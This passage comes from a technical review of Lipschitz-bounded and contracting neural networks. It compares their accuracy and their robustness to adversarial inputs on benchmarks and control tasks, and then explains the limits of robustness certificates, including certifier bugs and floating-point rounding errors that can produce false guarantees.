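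Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the tightest bounds. Lowering the bound from 100 to 40 raises the acyclic network's error by 2.9 percentage points, and lowering it from 40 to 10 adds another 9.9. The aircraft's resonances may be part of the reason. A structure vibrates strongly at its resonant frequencies, and a model can't reproduce a response that amplifies the input more than its Lipschitz bound allows. If the aircraft amplifies some inputs more than a bound of 10 allows, every network with that bound must make some of this error.

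The acyclic networks have the lower error at every bound, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, but Revay and colleagues don't regard the difference as significant. They don't report how many times they trained each model, so differences of this size could come from the random starting weights.

### Unconstrained networks on the same data

Revay and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network (RNN) with 340 neurons and an LSTM with 170. With a loose bound, the RENs had slightly lower test errors than the LSTM. They typically had about 10% of the RNN's observed sensitivity.

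In a separate test, Revay and colleagues added a small adversarial signal, with norm below 0.05, to the input of four trained models. The outputs changed 980, 290, 37 and 8.6 times as much as the inputs. The two largest factors can't belong to RENs with certified bounds of 100 or less, and the researchers describe both the RNN and the LSTM as very sensitive.

A weak search can't explain this result, because it could only make the RNN look more robust than it is. For a REN, the certificate guarantees that no search can find a ratio above the bound.

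Model size probably doesn't explain it either, since the unconstrained networks were, if anything, larger. All the models have about 118,000 trainable parameters, but most of the REN's belong to the free matrix X from the fourth section. The resulting acyclic REN uses about 40,000 weights, whereas the RNN has 340² = 115,600 weights between its neurons alone.

An earlier model, the Robust RNN, helps separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture. It is a REN with D₁₁ = 0. With contraction as the only constraint, its error was 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN under the same constraint. Both models have the same guarantee, so it can't account for the difference.

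The second benchmark is a Wiener–Hammerstein system, made up of a linear filter, a static nonlinear function and another linear filter. Only the training data contain strong process noise. With about 42,000 parameters per model, the RENs had about 1% of the RNN's observed sensitivity and again offered the best trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. The noise may be why the sensitivity gap is larger than on the F-16 data. An unconstrained network can fit noisy outputs by becoming steeper, as in the label-noise example in the fifth section.

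Neither the two benchmarks nor the image and control studies below include a network protected in another way, such as by training on attacked inputs. These experiments show how a Lipschitz bound compares with no protection, but not whether it is the best protection available.

### Handwritten digits

In their software paper, Barbara and colleagues trained two MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The one with a Lipschitz bound of 5 labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly, and the unconstrained one labelled 96.9% correctly. The difference is 70 images out of 10,000, and only one network of each kind was trained, so the result mainly shows that a bound of 5 did not visibly reduce accuracy.

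They then added random noise to every pixel. The unconstrained network soon lost accuracy as the noise increased, while the bounded one remained accurate with noise as large as 80% of the maximum pixel value. But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. Suppose a score changes linearly with the image. Random noise with standard deviation s in each of 784 pixels then changes the score by about s times the length of the score's weight vector. An attack with the same ℓ2 norm can point entirely along the weight vector, which has 28 times the effect.

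Pauli and colleagues did use attacks in their LipKernel study. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the ℓ2 norm of the total change within a limit. They compared an unconstrained convolutional network with three kinds of bounded network: LipKernel, networks built from the sandwich layers in the fourth section, and Orthogon, whose linear layers are orthogonal and so don't increase the distance between any two inputs.

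The table gives averages over three random initialisations. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within the stated distance.

| Network | Bound | Observed sensitivity | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, distance 0.42 | Accuracy under attack, size 1 | Accuracy under attack, size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
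| Unconstrained | none | 221.7 | 99.0% | 0% | 69.5% | 59.6% |
| Orthogon | 1 | 0.960 | 94.6% | 88.3% | 83.7% | 60.4% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 0.952 | 96.6% | 92.6% | 88.3% | 67.8% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 0.914 | 97.3% | 93.8% | 90.5% | 72.0% |
| Orthogon | 2 | 1.744 | 97.7% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 58.2% |
| LipKernel | 2 | 1.703 | 98.2% | 93.6% | 89.8% | 58.9% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 1.703 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 67.2% |
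| Orthogon | 4 | 2.894 | 98.8% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 46.0% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 3.110 | 98.9% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 39.7% |
| Sandwich | 4 | 2.969 | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% | 54.0% |

For the sandwich network with a bound of 1, between 93.8% and 97.3% of images resist every change of size 0.42. The lower figure is the certified accuracy, and the upper is the accuracy without attack, which the true share can't exceed. The unconstrained network has a certified accuracy of 0% because no useful proof is available, not because small attacks always succeed. It still labelled 69.5% of the images correctly under the attack of size 1.

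Accuracy rises with the bound, as it did on the F-16 data, but for a different reason. As in the fifth section, rescaling a classifier's scores changes its bound but not its labels, so if we rescaled the sandwich network with a bound of 4 to have a bound of 1, it would still be 99.3% accurate. The bound affects accuracy through training, because the cross-entropy loss falls as score margins grow. With a bound of 1, large margins require the boundaries between classes to be far from the training images. A bound of 4 allows the same margin at a quarter of the distance, which makes it easier to fit images close to a boundary. We can't rescale a vibration model's outputs, because they must match measured accelerations.

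The last column shows a surprising result. Under attacks of size 3, enough to turn nine black pixels white, the unconstrained network beats five of the nine bounded ones. In a second architecture, which uses average pooling, it beats all six bounded networks. Pauli and colleagues don't discuss this. The attack may have failed to find damaging changes. The unconstrained network lost only 2.3 points when the attack grew from size 2 to size 3, although its sensitivity is at least 221.7. When a network is very confident, the loss becomes almost flat, so its gradient may be too small to guide an attack. An attack on the score margin instead of the loss would help test this explanation. Until someone runs a stronger attack, the figures for the unconstrained network are best read as upper limits on its robustness.

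The accuracy lost to a bound also depends on the architecture. With pooling, LipKernel with a bound of 1 reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the unconstrained network. LipKernel's observed sensitivity was only 0.759, so it seems to have used less of the sensitivity its bound permitted than it did without pooling. MNIST is also an easy dataset, and the loss could be much larger on photographs.

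### Control policies under attack

A control policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, so a small error can grow over time. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested whether smoother policies cope better in two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and playing the video game Pong.

The best policy for the pendulum switches sharply between full torque in one direction and the other, so a small measurement error near the switching point can reverse the torque. An unconstrained network learned such a policy and achieved a test reward of −153. A sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 learned a smoother policy and scored slightly worse, at −157.

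The unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright when the measurements were either delayed by 0.1 seconds or attacked with changes of norm at most 0.11 at each step. The bounded policy could, with minor oscillations under attack. Its certificate partly explains this, because a change of 0.11 in the input can change the torque by at most 0.44 N·m, while the full range is from −1 to 1 N·m. The tolerance to delay is an experimental result that the certificate does not cover, since a late measurement can differ from the current one by any amount.

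Across ten random initialisations, robustness fell smoothly as the bound increased. However, a bound of 3 was too tight and worsened control. The attack was fairly strong because the attacker knew the pendulum's equations and optimised the measurement errors over windows of 50 steps to reduce the reward.

In Pong, the policy sees grayscale images and chooses paddle movements. The unconstrained convolutional network lost under very small random noise and under attacks a person would barely notice. A sandwich policy with a bound of 10 lost only when the noise was strong enough to make the game hard for a human, or when the attack was much more structured. Successful ℓ2 attacks tended to hide the puck and make the opponent's paddle appear somewhere else.

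These attacks searched only for the largest change in the policy's output on each frame, because the researchers couldn't differentiate through the game. A large change in output doesn't always lose a point, so an attack aimed at the final score might do more damage. Each setting had four initialisations.

Barbara and colleagues also compared different ways of enforcing the same bound. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers use a different rescaling for the same purpose. Sandwich layers produced a winning Pong policy with a bound of 10, but neither spectral normalization nor AOL layers ever did so with a bound of 20 or less. When the bound was small, the observed sensitivity of the spectrally normalized and AOL policies was far below it. They failed because their layers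 couldn't use all the sensitivity the bound allowed. A poor result at some γ can therefore be due to the construction instead of the bound.

The software paper by Barbara and colleagues has a simpler control example, in which a network with a bound of 20 pushes a simulated box to a target position. The network succeeded in all 60 tests, but the experiment included no attacks and no unconstrained network for comparison.

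### Learned state observers

A state observer estimates quantities that the sensors don't measure. Revay and colleagues train one by giving a contracting REN the current state, input and measurement of a simulated system and minimising its error in predicting the next state. If the prediction is exact, the system's true trajectory is also a trajectory of the observer. Because the observer is contracting, all its trajectories approach each other, so its estimate then converges to the true state from any starting guess.

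By the theorem, if prediction errors are at most ρ and the contraction rate is α, the estimation error eventually falls to at most 2ρ/(1 − α), times a factor that depends on the storage matrix P. If ρ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and this factor is 1, the limit is 0.2. The theorem requires the prediction error to be at most ρ at every possible state, but the error is measured only on samples during training.

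The test case was a reaction–diffusion equation, which appears in models of combustion. The observer had to estimate the state at 51 points from a single measurement at the centre and the known value at the boundary. The true state started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0, and the error quickly fell towards zero. A plain simulation of the same equation, also started at 0, never caught up with the true state, so the observer must have been using the measurement.

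In the second example, from the software paper, a contracting REN with 100 neurons estimated the position and velocity of a box on springs from the box's position alone. The REN's estimates nearly matched the true states after about 4 seconds in all 50 tests, with a small remaining error in velocity.

Both tests used simulated measurements without noise, and neither included an unconstrained network trained on the same data. An unconstrained observer might also have converged, but without the guarantee. Contraction alone does not give a known bound on the effect of sensor noise, so a comparison with noisy sensors would need observers with a chosen Lipschitz bound.

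### R2DNs on the same tasks

The R2DN, which replaces the REN's equilibrium layer with an ordinary deep network, was much faster than the REN in the fourth section's table. Barbara and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the two models with similar numbers of parameters. They used ten random seeds for each of three REN tasks (the F-16 data, the reaction–diffusion observer and the control of a linear system) and three for each of two image tasks. R2DNs were slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but more accurate as observers.

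For the control task, Revay and colleagues previously compared a contracting REN with a linear controller. The goal was to cancel disturbances while keeping the control signal between −5 and 5. A linear controller responds in proportion to the disturbance, so it had to respond weakly to small disturbances to stay within the limit for large ones. The REN could respond strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones.

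In the image tasks, the networks classify an image only after reading its last pixel, and the MNIST pixels arrive in a scrambled order. Contraction makes such tasks harder because the network has to retain information about pixels it read hundreds of steps earlier. If a pixel's effect on the state shrinks by 1% per step, less than 0.04% of it remains after 784 steps. If it shrinks by 0.1% per step, about 46% remains. A contracting network therefore has to learn a contraction rate very close to 1.

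Barbara and colleagues also fitted RENs and R2DNs of increasing size to a one-dimensional nonlinear function, with five seeds per size. The time for a gradient calculation rose with accuracy about 5.5 times as steeply for RENs as for R2DNs. On tasks that need large networks, an R2DN may therefore reach better accuracy with the same amount of computation.

The study has no robustness results to compare with these accuracies because Barbara and colleagues didn't attack the models. They leave Lipschitz-bounded R2DNs to a later comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy such networks lose.

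### Passivity, general constraints and hardware

Seven of the experiments above used Lipschitz bounds: the two vibration and filter benchmarks, two MNIST studies, the pendulum, Pong and the box controller. The others used contraction alone. None involved training a passive network or one with a general choice of (Q, S, R). RobustNeuralNetworks.jl can build both, but the three examples in its paper use neither. Revay and colleagues listed robot movements with passivity constraints as future work. Luong and Moon's mass on a damped spring, from the second section, is a case study of a more general dissipativity constraint, but one simple system can't show how much passivity reduces accuracy on other tasks.

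The F-16 study's method would also work for passivity. We could search for two input sequences that minimize ΣΔuₜᵀΔyₜ/‖Δu‖²_T. The smallest ratio found would be an upper bound on the true ν, and the certificate would give a lower bound. A robot that touches objects of unknown stiffness would be a relevant test case.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) gives conditions under which a REN is contracting and has both an upper and a lower bound on its sensitivity. The inverse of such a network is also a contracting REN with both kinds of bound. Experiments with these networks would have to measure how much accuracy is lost by imposing both bounds at once, because the lower bound also restricts the network by preventing it from ignoring any input.

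None of the experiments above used a constrained network to control a physical machine. The F-16 recordings come from a real aircraft, but the networks only predicted its vibrations afterwards. The pendulum, the box, the reaction–diffusion equation and the cart-poles of the fifth section were all simulated.

Recent work applies RENs to problems where hardware tests would be especially useful. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses them for flight control and describes Lipschitz bounds as essential for stability when the system model is inaccurate. *BoBDeLaN* uses a REN to infer a robot's operating context from past measurements, with a bound on how much measurement errors can change the result. Simulations can include delays and noise, as the pendulum and Pong studies do, but a physical machine can also have faults and dynamics that the simulation omits.

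## What a valid certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate for an incremental IQC proves one inequality about pairs of runs, under stated assumptions about the inputs, the starting states and the arithmetic. It does not by itself show that a classifier's label is right, that a controller's output can't jump, or that a feedback loop is safe.

### The safe radius of a classifier

Suppose the winning class i leads every other class j by at least a margin m. A perturbation Δu changes the lead over j by Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ, which is the inner product of Δy with a vector that has one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2|Δy| ≤ √2γ|Δu|. The label therefore can't change if

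|Δu| < m/(√2γ).

In the first section's example, with a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz bound of 5, this safe radius is 0.283 in the ℓ2 norm.

On a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.283, or 72 of the 255 grey levels, if only one pixel changes. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the norm of the perturbation can reach 28ε, so the guarantee only covers changes below about 0.010 per pixel, or two grey levels.

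Many harmless changes to an image are far larger than the safe radius. If a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black. The change has norm √40 ≈ 6.3, which is 22 times that radius. The network may well give the shifted image the same label, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

We can often enlarge the radius by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, multiply the norms of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between two rows of the output weights. If the output matrix has just two rows, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their difference has length 0.632. The general formula replaces this length with √2 times the norm of the whole matrix. That product is 1.897, so the direct bound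 triples the radius.

With a local Lipschitz bound, the perturbed input must also stay inside the region where the bound holds, which Hashemi and colleagues call the input set. The function f(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) from the third section has a local bound of 0 between u = 2 and u = 3. If a classifier answers "high" when f exceeds 0.5, the radius formula gives an infinite radius at u = 2.5, although the answer changes at u = 0.5. The certificate is valid only up to a distance of 0.5, where the input reaches the edge of the region.

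### A stable label can be wrong

A constant network gives every image the same scores, so it satisfies every Lipschitz bound. If one score is higher than the others, the network's safe radius is infinite for every image, but it classifies only 10% of images correctly when the ten digits are equally common.

Trained networks can also give wrong answers that are certified as robust. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified a network on HIGGS, a particle-physics task with two classes. In exact arithmetic, 82.9% of the test points had a certificate, but only 62.7% had a certificate and were classified correctly. For about one test point in five, the certificate guaranteed that small changes would not correct a wrong answer. The more useful figure is the 62.7%, which the seventh section calls certified accuracy and Murray calls verified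 robust accuracy.

No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust everywhere, because some inputs must lie next to a boundary between labels. For those inputs the margin is close to zero, and so is the safe radius, however small γ is.

### Sequences and starting states

If a sensor is off by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the error has ℓ2 norm 0.01·√1000 ≈ 0.316. A Lipschitz bound of 10 then permits an output difference of norm 3.16. As the first section explained, all of that difference may fall in a single step.

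One system that reaches this limit outputs zero for 999 steps, then 0.316 times the sum of all 1,000 readings. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.316·√1000 = 10, and an error of 0.01 in every reading changes its final output by 3.16. A recurrent classifier that processes an image pixel by pixel and outputs a class only at the end has the same structure.

Bounding the difference between two runs at each step requires extra information. Suppose each update shrinks the state difference to at most α times its size, and an input difference of size δ adds at most bδ. If two runs start from the same state, their states then differ by at most bδ/(1 − α), however long they run. With α = 0.9, b = 1 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.1.

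Two runs may also start from different states, and then the slack term matters. For the Lipschitz matrices, the definition in the first section gives

‖Δy‖²_T ≤ γ²‖Δu‖²_T + γ·d(a, b).

The Lipschitz inequality in Barbara and colleagues' software paper has two initial states, a and b, but omits the slack term at the end. Taken literally, it means that two runs with the same input always have identical outputs, even if they start from different states. The system xₜ₊₁ = ½xₜ + uₜ with yₜ = xₜ is a counterexample. If its two starting states are 3 apart, the outputs differ by 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on, and the squares of these differences add up to 12. With γ = 2 and d = 9, the correct inequality allows up to 18. The paper's two passivity inequalities also omit the slack. Revay and colleagues state the same special cases for runs that share an initial state, where no slack is needed.

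If a controller restarts during operation, its memory differs from what it would have been without the restart, and γ alone does not bound the effect on its output.

### Assumptions about the feedback loop

Passivity on its own does not limit gain, as the second section showed with u + u³. Near u = 10, a sensor error of 0.01 changes that function's output by about 3.

Delay can also make a passivity argument fail. In a simple example, a plant adds a disturbance w to its input, and a controller multiplies the plant's output y by −k and feeds it back. Without delay, y = w − ky, so y = w/(1 + k), which is stable for every positive k. If the controller's response arrives one step late, yₜ = wₜ − kyₜ₋₁, and at k = 3 every error triples in size at each step. A small-gain argument still works because a fixed delay does not increase a signal's ℓ2 norm, and the delayed loop is stable for k below 1.

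A passivity certificate for a continuous-time plant does not prove that the loop is stable when the controller is sampled. The plant dy/dt = u is passive, with storage ½y², and the feedback u = −ky drives y to zero for every positive k. But if a digital controller reads y every 0.1 seconds and holds u constant in between, the sampled output follows yₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1k)yₜ, which diverges when k exceeds 20.

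A small-gain proof also fails if the assumed bound on the plant's Lipschitz constant is too low, as in the fifth section. Tests can't rule this out, because the largest ratio of output difference to input difference they find is only a lower bound on the true constant. Even with a correct plant model, the loop may converge to a moving trajectory instead of a fixed point, as the sixth section showed.

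### Errors in the certifier

A proof on paper doesn't protect against mistakes in the program that applies it. Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues, which bounds a classifier's Lipschitz constants and compares them with its margins.

One bug affected models with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes leave the true Lipschitz constants the same, but the program began to compute constants that were much too small. It reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

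The other bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that made every score zero, and the program would certify it at any radius. The rounding problem had an effect similar to that of the first bug, because the computed Lipschitz constant of a model with tiny weights could be exactly zero.

Certifiers can also fail because they use an unsuitable algorithm. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a matrix's norm, approaches the true value from below, so a certifier that stops early uses too small a Lipschitz bound. For the matrix diag(3, 1), whose norm is 3, one step from the vector (0.1, 1) gives an estimate of 1.04. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of squared entries, then repeats the calculation on WᵀW and takes a further square root. For the same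 matrix, the first three estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved the code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. Murray reports that the exact fractions made it slow, taking tens of hours to compute the norms for a CIFAR-10 network. His own version took 19.5 seconds, using ordinary 64-bit numbers and tracking the rounding error so that the result is never too small.

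### Rounding at the edge of the radius

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a computed certified radius can be slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for attacks within that gap. For a linear classifier, they moved the input towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For ReLU networks, they used the linear function that the network computes near the current input to find the direction.

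Two tests were used to count successful attacks. The weak test requires the attack's norm, computed with ordinary rounding, to be within the radius. The strong test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm to be within the radius. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weak test and about 5% under the strong one. On linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% under the weak test and 0.16% under the strong one.

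Under the weak test, neural network verifiers also issued false certificates. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 successful attacks on an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. β-CROWN, which propagates bounds through the layers, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a network with a single hidden neuron.

Many of these failures matter little in practice, because the attack lies almost exactly at the certified distance. However, subtracting a small constant from the radius does not fix the problem in general, because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that they could attack even after reducing the radius by 0.1. To fix this, they used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outwards at every step. When they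 used the lower limit as the certified radius, the success rate of their attacks on random linear classifiers fell to zero.

### Rounding in the network itself

An exact certifier can still give a false guarantee because the network also rounds its calculations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers, only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it until the network gave a different label when run.

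This worked in 82 of 320 cases, spread over two datasets and five ways of computing a convolution. The results depend heavily on the method, which determines the order and type of operations. On CIFAR-10, the fastest but least accurate method on the graphics processor failed on 25 of 32 images, while another failed on 6. A guarantee that holds for a network on one machine can therefore fail on another, even with the same weights.

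An attacker who can choose the weights has more options. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to build networks whose computed robustness differs from their actual robustness. Jia and Rinard built networks that fool CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, in the same way. CROWN had not certified any of the borderline images in Jia and Rinard's first experiment, which suggested that loose bounds might compensate for rounding errors.

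Murray tested this idea on Lipschitz certificates, using Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. He repeatedly halved the line between a test image and an attacked version with a different label to find two nearly identical images on either side of the decision boundary. On all three networks, he found images certified as robust whose label changed within the certified radius. In 32-bit arithmetic, those radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificate for any unmodified test image.

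Murray then modified the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier's Lipschitz bounds don't depend on the biases. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to a signal of 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The modified network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found attacks within that radius for 24 of them. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search can miss attacks, so the true numbers may be higher.

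Murray requires the margin to exceed Lε + E, where L bounds the change in the margin per unit change in the input and E bounds the rounding error over the ball of radius ε. A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't replace E, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are. The table shows the share of test points that are certified and correct. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten E.

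| Task | Accuracy | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit | 32-bit, with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59% | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

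CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the perturbations, and larger inputs cause larger rounding errors. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. The correction causes no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no points.

### Solver tolerances in LMI certificates

None of these attacks targets an LMI certificate or a network with memory, but both have the same weakness. A semidefinite solver stops when the LMI holds up to a tolerance, so the largest eigenvalue μ of the matrix M from the third section may be slightly above zero. In that case, the proof gives only |Δy|² ≤ L²|Δu|² + μ|z|², where z contains Δu and the differences in all the neurons' outputs.

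We can repair the bound by using the layers' norms to calculate a constant c such that the neurons' outputs together change by at most c|Δu|. Then |z|² ≤ (1 + c²)|Δu|², so √(L² + μ(1 + c²)) is a valid Lipschitz bound. With L = 5, μ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 100, the bound is 5.001. The calculation needs a guaranteed upper limit on μ, not the solver's estimate. It also covers only the solver's error, so rounding in the running network needs a separate allowance.

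In a recurrent network, rounding errors enter the state at every step, but contraction keeps them from building up without limit. If each step adds an error of at most e and shrinks earlier errors by a factor α, the total stays below e/(1 − α). For e = 10⁻⁷ and α = 0.999, this bound is 10⁻⁴.

### Whether a tight bound costs accuracy

Barbara and colleagues warn that a very small Lipschitz bound γ can limit a network's performance, but Revay and colleagues cite evidence that Lipschitz bounds improve performance on new data. Both can be right, because the effect of a bound depends on the task and on how far apart the classes are.

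For a classifier, a small Lipschitz bound does not by itself rule out any set of labels, because we can rescale the scores, as in the fifth section. Robustness at a useful radius can also be compatible with perfect accuracy. Suppose any two inputs from classes A and B are at least 2r apart, and let

f(x) = ½[distance from x to B − distance from x to A].

Each distance changes by at most |Δx|, so f has a Lipschitz bound of 1. f is at least r on every input in A and at most −r on every input in B, so its sign labels them all correctly, with a safe radius of r.

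If two inputs with different labels are less than 2r apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at radius r on both, because their midpoint would need two labels. The most accurate classifier may therefore not be the most robust. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the label is "yes" between 5 and 5.1 and "no" elsewhere. A perfect classifier is correct and robust to changes of 0.1 on only 97% of inputs, because every input between 4.9 and 5.2 is within 0.1 of an input with the other label. A classifier that always answers "no" is correct and robust on 99%.

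The result for separated classes also does not account for the difficulty of training. The function f uses the distance to every possible member of each class, but a network is trained on only a sample. The network may have too few neurons to represent f, or training may not find f.

The limit is stricter when the output must match a target, because we can't rescale the output. Suppose two inputs are 1 apart and their targets differ by 10. A network with γ = 4 can separate its two outputs by at most 4, so at least one output must be wrong by 3 or more.

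Murray's 2026 results show how hard it is to tell whether a point lacks a certificate because the network is fragile or because the proof is weak. On CIFAR-10, the exact certificate covers 46.1% of the test points, and attacks show that at least 33.4% are not robust. The remaining 20.5% may or may not be robust. A better proof might certify some of them, but not the 33.4%. Network size doesn't seem to be the main limit on the HIGGS task, where the certified share stayed near 82.5% as the width grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons. However, Murray didn't train matching networks without the robustness objective, so his results don't show how much that objective reduces accuracy.

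### Limits in the ℓ∞ norm

Converting an ℓ2 radius into a per-pixel limit divides it by √n for an image with n pixels, and for some tasks this loss is unavoidable. One example is a classifier that reports whether any pixel is white, using the score max(x) − ½. On a completely black image, its answer changes only if some pixel rises by ½, so every pixel can change by nearly ½ at once without affecting it. But raising a single pixel by ½ is a change with ℓ2 norm ½, so even a perfect ℓ2 certificate guarantees only ½/28, or about 0.018, per pixel on a 784-pixel image.

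Measuring every layer in the ℓ∞ norm instead can give worse results. A layer has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1 if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 1 and the activation function's slope stays between −1 and 1. Suppose we compare the black image with each of the 784 images that have one white pixel. The absolute changes in any first-layer neuron's output add up to at most 1 over all 784 comparisons. The same bound holds in the next layer, because the absolute weights into each neuron again add up to at most 1, and so on up to the final score.

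For at least one of the 784 images, the score differs from the black image's score by at most 1/784. If the two scores have opposite signs, one of them is within 1/1568 of zero, and the certified radius for that image is about 0.0006 instead of ½.

This argument applies only to a particular kind of network and proof. A layer that takes the maximum of its inputs also has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1, and it solves the task with a radius of ½. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum too, but by the same argument the product of its layers' ℓ∞ bounds must be at least 784, even though its true Lipschitz constant is 1. A proof that covers all the layers together could in principle give a much better bound.

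Experiments also show a large gap between the two norms. Murray's ℓ2 radius of 0.3 on MNIST converts to 0.0107 per pixel. Jia and Rinard trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks, and MIPVerify certified 94.63% of its test images at 0.1 per pixel, about nine times as much. The two results use different networks and verifiers. Jia and Rinard also showed that rounding errors can make MIPVerify's certificates fail at the boundary, but these errors are far too small to explain the gap. However, the ℓ2 certificate covers a change of 0.3 in a single pixel, which the ℓ∞ certificate does not.

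Murray also compared his certifier on the same networks with DeepPoly, a verifier that tracks upper and lower limits for each neuron. He gave DeepPoly the converted ℓ∞ limits, which cover only part of the ℓ2 ball. In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly had the higher verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 41.3% against 36.0%. On Fashion MNIST, DeepPoly reached 49.4%, while the Lipschitz certificate reached 79.5% for the larger set of perturbations. These networks were trained to have small ℓ2 Lipschitz bounds, which probably favours the Lipschitz certificate.
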